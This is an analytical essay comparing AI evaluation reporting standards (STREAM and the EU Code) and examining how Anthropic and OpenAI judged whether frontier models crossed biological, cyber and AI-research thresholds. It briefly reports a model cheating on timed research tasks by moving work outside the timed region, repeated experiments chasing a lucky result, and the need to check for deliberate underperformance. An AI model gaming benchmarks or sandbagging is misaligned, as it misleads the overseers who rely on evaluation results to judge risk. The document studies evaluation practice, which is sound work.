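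The signatory must then leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Developers rarely discuss their past accuracy, although it is a useful check on overconfidence. Anthropic changed its position on Mythos 5.2 one day after release, so it should leave a wider margin in its next judgement about AI research.

A developer can do less, including skipping the outside evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The models must also have no known difference, such as a new ability, that could materially raise the risk. The reference model must have completed the full assessment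 or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. This should limit long chains of comparison, because a model that skipped part of the assessment apparently cannot be the reference for the next one.

The benchmark condition is hard to meet with one test. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, which is still too few to rule out a real gain of several points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer would need more questions, or several tests, to show that a difference is negligible.

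### Where the two agree

The table compares STREAM with the Code's safety chapter.

| Question | STREAM | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | Not unless a developer signs; the AI Act's underlying duties bind all providers of the most advanced models on the EU market |
| Who receives the report? | The public | The EU's AI Office |
| Which tests does it cover? | Chemical and biological benchmarks | All kinds of evaluation, for all systemic risks |
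| Does the test have to be sound? | No, the developer only has to describe it | Yes |
| Elicitation | Describe it | Match attackers and expected use, and describe it |
| Statistical uncertainty | Report a confidence interval or similar measure | Appendix 3 names no particular measure |
| Human baseline | Report one, or explain why there is none | Compare scores with one where applicable |
| Samples | One example question and answer | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
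| What would change the conclusion? | State the evidence, and whether the developer registered it in advance | State the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold |
| Outside evaluators | Needed only to vouch for details the developer withholds | Required, with exceptions |

Both documents require developers to link the test to a threat, describe how testers elicited the model's abilities, and explain what would overturn the conclusion, but neither sets a minimum number of questions or an acceptable miss rate. A developer could follow both and still run a test too small to support its claim, although an official could object on the basis of the Code's general demand for rigour.

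The Code's random samples are a better safeguard than STREAM's single example, because the developer cannot choose them. The AI Office can also ask for more. But the office must keep what it receives confidential, so readers of a system card depend on the developer to publish similar material.

The documents also differ in what they require developers to report about what would change the conclusion, and a reviewer needs both kinds of information. STREAM's requirement covers results already obtained, so a reader can check whether the tests could have gone against the developer. The Code's requirement mostly covers future changes, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable.

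### Guidance from other bodies

Federal guidance on evaluation in the United States is voluntary. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2025 guidance from the US AI Safety Institute in support of several criteria. They cite it, for example, when they recommend giving people in a baseline group enough time, suitable tools and strong incentives, and when they say that tests should resemble real misuse more closely than multiple-choice questions do. NIST, which houses the institute, has since published the advice on statistical uncertainty described earlier. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, binds large developers.

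Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of an evaluation and the setting it is meant to inform, and document the metrics, data and procedure. It is part of a series with contributions from the EU's AI Office and from institutes in France and Singapore.

Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the circumstances in which an evaluation took place. According to McCaslin and colleagues, an audit card records any independent review and any limits on resources, such as computing power and access to data. Knowing these limits would help a reader judge a low score from an outside tester, who may have had too little computing power to bring out the model's best performance.

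### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored three reports against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, and all three were published before STREAM. For most benchmarks, two of them scored each criterion separately and then settled disagreements with the third. Only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The companies could object before the scores became final. All three researchers had also helped to write STREAM, so the study shows how far the reports meet the standard but doesn't establish whether its requirements are the right ones.

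Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, even partially. The reporting on individual benchmarks met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory benchmark and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

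Reed and colleagues found it especially notable that no report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion. The last two omissions matter most when a developer wants to reassure readers, who cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the way it was tested, or whether any score would have changed the developer's view.

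The study also shows how an omitted detail can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. It had used an early variant in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so a developer that compared the two models only on the early variant would have missed a real gain. OpenAI could not have known about the recommendation, which appeared after its report.

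Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model scored higher than experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, a reader who saw the human scores would worry more than one who saw only a modest improvement on the previous Gemini.

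Many of the improvements would take little work. A developer can copy the number of questions and the human baseline from a benchmark's original paper, and each company included some details that the others left out.

### Reports since then

Three reports from a few months of 2025 provide little evidence about current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers reported about elicitation with the Code's requirements. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that Anthropic had reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts in some biological ones. It made a similar comparison for outside testing in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*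 (2025).

Fully scoring a 2026 report would require going through every benchmark in it, but the system cards described earlier are enough to check a few criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card nearly meets the rule about non-core evaluations because it lists them separately.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 does worse on model versions. STREAM requires a clear label for each evaluation and, if the tested version differs from the released one, an estimate of the difference in capability. The card's statements about snapshots conflict, although Anthropic discusses how the versions differ, which would count in its favour.

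Reports are still weakest on what evidence would change their conclusions. STREAM doesn't cover red teaming, but a criterion requiring that evidence to be stated would be just as useful there, since Anthropic no longer publishes a figure for its red teamers' grades.

Readers can also learn something about how long OpenAI had to interpret SecureBio's results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two working days after SecureBio's final report was due. OpenAI already had the preliminary findings, but it had little time to act on anything new in the final report.

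### Details that could help attackers

Developers often withhold details, saying they could help an attacker, which is a legitimate concern for biological tests. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it confirms that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the independent party provides a statement about them. That party might confirm that the testers followed good elicitation practice.

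Redaction also solves part of the problem. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can remove a pathogen's name from an example question and still show what kind of task it is. Publishing one question carries much less risk of leaking the test into training data than publishing all of them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers by how widely it should be shared. Developers can publish high-level findings, public benchmark results and the limits of a study. They should share fully specified threat models and in-depth methods only within trusted networks, and disclose specific vulnerabilities and private datasets only in private. This is more cautious than STREAM and conflicts with it to some extent, because under STREAM reports should describe elicitation methods in great detail unless the details are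 sensitive.

The Forum also allows the tier for some items, including the key findings, to depend on the results. This makes sense for security, since an alarming result may point to a dangerous use. But the public could then see reassuring results in full and worrying ones only in outline. A third party's statement should therefore cover whether the published results are a fair selection, as well as whether the withheld ones are sound.

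Such a statement is only as good as the third party's independence. Outside testers depend on developers for access and often need permission to publish. To address this, SecureBio follows its own principles and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. It has published reports on its pre-release assessments independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. When evaluators study a model after release, the Code lets signatories delay publication by no more than 30 working days in most cases.

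### A minimum for reassurance and a minimum for precaution

No published document contains the two lists below. They are a synthesis of STREAM, the Code and the evidence in earlier sections. A low score should reassure a decision-maker only if all of these hold:

1. The test covers a step that the attacker in the threat model cannot avoid, and is easier than the real step.
2. The developer wrote down the model version, the number of attempts and the line beforehand, along with the result that would have changed its decision.
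3. Testers used the released model or showed that their version was at least as capable, and refusals did not lower the score.
4. Elicitation at least matched what the attacker could do, and the score had levelled off as the computing budget grew.
5. The upper end of the confidence interval is below the line, with a margin for later improvements.
6. Someone who did not write the test checked the questions the model failed, and checked that the grader had not rejected good answers.
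7. Testers looked for deliberate underperformance and did not simply count cheating as failure.
8. A qualified outsider has seen whatever the developer cannot publish, and confirms these points.

A high score justifies precaution on much less:

1. The test has a plausible link to a step in a threat model.
2. The score is high compared with a relevant baseline, such as experts or novices without the model.
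3. A brief check finds no leaked answers, cheating or lenient grading that would explain it.

The lists differ partly because most mistakes in testing lower the score, and a developer has to rule each one out before relying on a low score. Far fewer kinds of mistake can make a weak model look strong. The consequences of a wrong score differ too, since a developer can relax an unnecessary safeguard later but may be unable to undo the harm from an unsafe release.

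Test results that meet the shorter list justify safeguards but do not prove that the model is dangerous. Current scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, meet it.

The longer list is demanding, and some prominent evidence does not meet it. The Active Site laboratory trial fails the third requirement for any model released in late 2026, because its participants used older models. Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 rests on red teaming, to which the same requirements apply with small changes. The case falls short on the second requirement because the company named no red-teaming result that would have changed its conclusion. It also falls short on the third because the tested version may have been weaker than the released one.

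### The cost of strict minimums

McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work of reporting. They wrote sample answers for every criterion, found that many needed only a few sentences, and supplied a three-page template. This does not reduce the work of testing, and a proper check of failed questions or a series of runs at larger budgets may take days when developers have only a few weeks before a release.

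The simplest way to reduce the reporting work is to apply the full list only to load-bearing evaluations. Suppose a report contains 12 open-ended benchmarks and its conclusion rests on three of them (the numbers are invented). With automated grading and a human baseline, 18 STREAM criteria apply to each benchmark separately. Reporting all 12 in full would require 216 answers, while reporting only the three load-bearing ones in full would require 54. STREAM has no such exemption, apart from the lighter rule on what a non-core score can show, but a future version could reasonably add one.

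Developers can also do much of the work months ahead, before the model exists. They can choose the threat model, write the plan, set the threshold and have outsiders review the questions. The remaining checks cover the model's version, its elicitation, the uncertainty in its score and any signs of cheating or underperformance.

Strict requirements may also encourage box-ticking, where a developer writes a plausible sentence under every heading without improving a single test. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specific facts, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, because a general description of how the developer built the test is easy to write and hard to check. Random samples of the model's answers also help, since a reviewer can compare them with the developer's account of the grading.

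If time runs out before every check is complete, the developer can treat the low score as inconclusive and still release the model on schedule with the safeguards it would use if the capability were present, provided that those safeguards are ready and work. The burden of incomplete testing then falls on the developer and its users, mostly as blocked harmless requests, rather than on the public as unmeasured risk.

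## Judging risk when the tests are saturated

A developer can run a sound test and still learn little from it if the model gets everything right. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 hacking puzzles from the public benchmark Cybench, ten times each, and the model solved every puzzle every time. The result shows that the model can do what the hardest puzzle requires, but not how much more it can do.

A developer whose tests are saturated can build harder ones, treat the threshold as crossed, base its case on safeguards, rely on trends and expert opinion, or delay.

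### The case for each response, and its cost

Only a harder test can produce new evidence that could either raise or lower the judged risk. For cybersecurity, Anthropic moved from puzzles to real software. In one test, the model received 50 groups of crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and had to turn one into a working attack, with 250 attempts in total. Nearly every successful attempt used the same two bugs, so Anthropic ran the test again without them. Mythos Preview beat earlier models both times, so the test could still distinguish between models. But such tests take skilled people a long time to build and may not stay useful for long. ExploitBench was essentially saturated too by November, according to thezvi.

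A developer can treat the threshold as crossed without settling what the model can do, as Anthropic did with CB-1. This approach blocks some harmless requests from users and leaves the public with a poorer understanding of the risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

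If the case rests on safeguards, evaluators can test something that is still measurable, such as how often attackers get past a classifier. This works only for threats that the safeguards can stop. Classifiers aimed at outside users don't help if the danger comes from the developer's own researchers using the model to build its successor.

Trends and expert opinion are still available when every test is saturated, and experts may notice weaknesses that no test was designed to find. However, Anthropic calls trends "highly noisy and backward-looking" and describes reports from its staff as inherently subjective.

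Delay gives a developer time to improve its tests and safeguards, at the risk of losing income and falling behind competitors. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The company wants to protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards before training starts, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. A delay helps resolve uncertainty about a model only if the developer uses the time to gather evidence.

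### The AI research threshold in April 2026

Anthropic's judgement about AI research shows how much a developer can conclude from trends and opinion. The threat is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Under the policy in force in April, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically accelerated progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Faster progress from hiring more people or buying more computing power would not count.

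Anthropic previously relied on a set of research tasks to rule this out. A model that failed them lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up research. The table gives the scores Anthropic still reports, with its estimates of the human effort each line represents.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
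| Forecast a time series (error, so lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speed up the training of a language model | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Train a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Write a compiler | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Second internal set of tasks | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Mythos Preview fell below the threshold only on the compiler task. That one miss would be a poor basis for a rule-out, because the scores depend heavily on elicitation. With an experimental scaffold, the older Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the first task, more than double its standard score. Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat, one of which was to move the work outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded the affected attempts and did not use any of the task scores in its judgement.

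Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought that the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffolding. Respondents said the model's weaknesses included managing itself through a vague, week-long task, checking its own work and judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these counts, as they had for the previous model, but held none this time.

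### The slope of the capability index

The survey could not show whether progress was speeding up, so Anthropic introduced a measure based on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Anthropic's version combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one score per model. The company fits one line to the scores of its earlier frontier models and another to the scores of its later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier. A ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

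The result depends on where the second line begins. Anthropic tried three starting points and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The lines are based on only a few models. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its index score uncertain.

Anthropic describes the measure as a rule-out, on the grounds that if progress has not accelerated at all, AI cannot be accelerating it. Even that inference has a gap, because help from AI could offset a slowdown with another cause. In any case, progress had accelerated, and most of the range was above 2. Whether the model had crossed the threshold now depended on what had caused the acceleration. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

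1. Human researchers made the advances behind the gains. Anthropic interviewed them, and concluded that the AI models of the time had given no significant help.
2. The slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it cannot show what that model will contribute.
3. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but progress also depends on computing power, so it speeds up by much less.
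4. Staff made several early claims that the model had delivered a major research contribution alone. When Anthropic investigated, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence of the four and the hardest to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret. It gave outside reviewers more information but does not report any conclusion from them on this point. The second reason is correct, but it also means the slope cannot give a timely warning.

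The third reason depends on the elasticity of progress, which measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. A simple version of the relationship is:

speed-up of progress = (gain in productivity)^elasticity

Anthropic gives no figure for the elasticity, but estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one staff reported. That would be a roughly 40-fold gain, which implies an elasticity of about 0.19. At that elasticity, the reported fourfold gain would multiply the pace by about 1.3, well short of the threshold of 2. An elasticity of 0.5 would have put the model exactly at the threshold.

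METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before release. Another group of outside testers gave an early version an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights. It found four of them, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the four. The model missed the fifth partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and tested them too little. It also had very little time, so the result may understate its ability. But the problem was unusually easy to verify, which makes it more suitable for AI than most research.

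### Which evidence carried the conclusion

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. The reversal check shows that this conclusion did not rest on the task scores or the slope, because Anthropic reached it even though both had come out badly.

The interviews about the cause of the acceleration were load-bearing because, if the researchers had said that AI was responsible for most of the gains, Anthropic would have had evidence of roughly the acceleration its threshold describes. The other load-bearing evidence was the company's daily experience of using the model, which it calls the most significant factor. The Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees, observed their research, and judged that the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

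Anthropic published three examples of failures to support this impression. The model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four errors, even after asking for a fact-check. It gave two confident and contradictory answers to a question that one quick experiment could settle. It also ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of the same code, to try to get a lucky measurement. These are serious weaknesses in a researcher, but readers cannot tell how often they occur or how often human researchers make comparable mistakes.

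As evidence for reassurance, daily use does well on elicitation, because staff spent weeks trying to get real work out of the model with the company's own tools. But it falls short on most of the other requirements, since Anthropic did not say in advance what observation would have changed its mind, the examples came from several versions of the model, and a general impression has no margin of error.

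The survey has a wide margin of error. If the 18 people were a random sample of staff, the 95% Wilson interval for the share who thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague would run from 1% to 26%. The question also matched an older threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that until February, Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The answers are still relevant to half of the new threshold, because a model that cannot replace a junior researcher certainly cannot replace all researchers. But such a model might still double the pace of research by being extremely good at a few things.

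METR (2026) had similar objections to the AI research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which also relied on a staff survey. Its reviewers judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. They thought the survey provided little evidence because of its size, the way Anthropic framed the questions and how hard it is for people to judge such things accurately. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The April card discusses that possibility but treats it as unlikely by default.

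A controlled trial would be better than a survey, but trials have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that a growing number of software developers declined to join its productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who depend most on AI are therefore missing from the results, so the measured gain is probably too small. Participants who run several AI agents at once also can't reliably report how long each task took.

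Output counts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, Anthropic could also be right about April, because at the elasticity implied above, doubling researchers' output would make progress only about 1.14 times as fast.

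### The judgement from August to November

Anthropic updated the AI research threshold between February and August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so its later judgements did not use exactly the same test. In the August report, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

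A reader of the public version could not have known how close the judgement was. In the Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September, Anthropic described the model's effect on internal research as in line with current trends. In the Opus 5.5 card three weeks later, it said that its measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Anthropic reported in both cards that outside testing was consistent with its judgement.

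Between mid-August and late October, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that scores on the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It also reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

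If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, which doesn't include uncertainty about the 80%. If the threshold is read strictly, as counting only AI's contribution, this evidence is too weak to say confidently whether it has been crossed. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold looked already crossed.

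Part of Anthropic's April reasoning probably still holds, namely that large gains in productivity produce much smaller gains in progress. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that its best internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but at an elasticity of 0.19, a 12-fold productivity gain would speed up progress by about 1.6 times, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's own figures.

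The argument that humans deserved the credit now looks weaker. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic reports that a lasting change of slope now fits its index better than the one-time jump it had reported earlier. A few human breakthroughs would probably produce a jump, while a lasting change suggests a continuing cause, such as help from AI. The findings of the April interviews could still be correct, since AI may have become important only later.

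Mythos 5.2 also did much better on research tasks. thezvi quotes findings that it solved a clear majority of problems in an internal set, where each problem represented about a month of unpublished academic work. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was not certain.

When Anthropic accepted in its stock market filing that it had met the threshold, it relied on the policy's wording, which covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. It also admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. The word "expect" lets a company act before the change shows up in a backward-looking index. This could also have helped in April, when Anthropic knew that the slope could not measure what its newest model would contribute.

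Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies him as the company's responsible scaling officer. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also promises a report on where the company stands against its policy. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

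### OpenAI's precautionary designations

OpenAI responded differently to similar uncertainty in cybersecurity. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High and applied the safeguards for that level without first having to establish that the model was that dangerous.

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. That level requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it designated the model Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model, starting with a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

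At each step, uncertainty counted in favour of safeguards. If Anthropic had used this approach for AI research in April, it would probably have treated the threshold as crossed given a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3. Instead, it looked for reasons to believe the threshold had not been crossed, and outsiders could not check the reasons it found.

OpenAI's approach denies defenders some useful help, because many of their requests look like those of attackers. It also makes the label less informative, because "High as a precaution" may describe a dangerous model or one that OpenAI could not test well enough. This second problem is smaller if the developer keeps testing, as OpenAI did between August and September, and then publishes whether the tests resolved the doubt.

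Precaution is also easier in cybersecurity than in AI research. A developer can refuse dangerous requests from outsiders and still sell the model for other work. To take the same precaution with AI research, it would have to restrict its own staff and give up some of the speed the model adds to their research. Anthropic is now trying a mild form of this restriction. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, it will not use a new frontier model for research on stronger models, except safety research, for the first 14 days after training.

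### Why Anthropic moved away from rule-in and rule-out

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether each model required a particular set of safeguards, so its system cards explained whether each evaluation could rule a capability in or out. Version 3.0, from February 2026, still requires the company to say which thresholds a model has crossed, but gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk that combines the model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards.

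Anthropic defends the change by arguing that thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to get a clearer answer, but the result was ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial's result came in.

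Overall risk is also what matters to the public. A model above a threshold may pose little risk if it has good safeguards, while a model just below one may be dangerous if stolen. A policy focused on whether a model has crossed a threshold can distract from both cases.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, describe another argument for the change. Under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have led to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. With less at stake, the company might be more candid. The old commitments were also weaker than many people believed, because the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the update on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise points out that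 Anthropic could always revise the policy.

Critics answer that the new policy is too vague to hold anyone to. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety and then judges the strength of that argument itself. He calls the evaluations "vibes-based" and thinks a company can always convince itself if a release matters enough. He also points out that the policy has no mechanism to stop a release. Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably, mainly because the Risk Reports give the public more information, but they share the concern about self-assessment. Version 3.0 requires independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly.

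The defence explains why Anthropic could no longer rely on a single test score, but gives no reason for the company not to say what evidence would change its mind. It can specify that evidence for an overall judgement too, and doing so matters more than it does for a test score, because readers cannot check a general argument against a published threshold.

### What stating the conditions in advance would add

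STREAM already asks developers of chemical and biological tests to state what evidence could have overturned their conclusion. A similar statement would be useful in judgements about AI research, where the conclusion can depend on which figure is compared with the threshold. The estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88, with a 95% interval reaching 2.28. The model would have exceeded a threshold of 2 if Anthropic had promised to act on the upper end of the interval, but not if it had promised to act on the central estimate. Counting only 80% of the acceleration as AI's contribution would lower the upper end to about 2.02, still just above the threshold.

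Either rule would be defensible, though the first carries a larger risk of acting too late and the second a larger risk of acting unnecessarily. A company that has not chosen between them before seeing the estimate can adopt whichever gives the more convenient answer. Readers cannot tell whether it did, even if it acted in good faith.

Anthropic could also turn its staff's impressions from daily use into a test that current models have not saturated. Its staff survey already identified weaknesses, such as difficulty managing a vague, week-long task. Before the next release, Anthropic could choose ten real projects of that kind and commit to treating the threshold as crossed if the model completed five of them without a researcher intervening (both numbers are invented). Staff who had not worked on the model could judge the results.

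Fixed conditions may become outdated within months, and if meeting one has a severe consequence, the developer again has an incentive to avoid triggering it. A developer can reduce both problems by attaching a modest consequence to each condition, such as a full outside review before release, and by publishing any change to the conditions before it sees the next model's results. It could still judge the model safe after a condition was met, but it would have to explain publicly why it was overriding its own rule.
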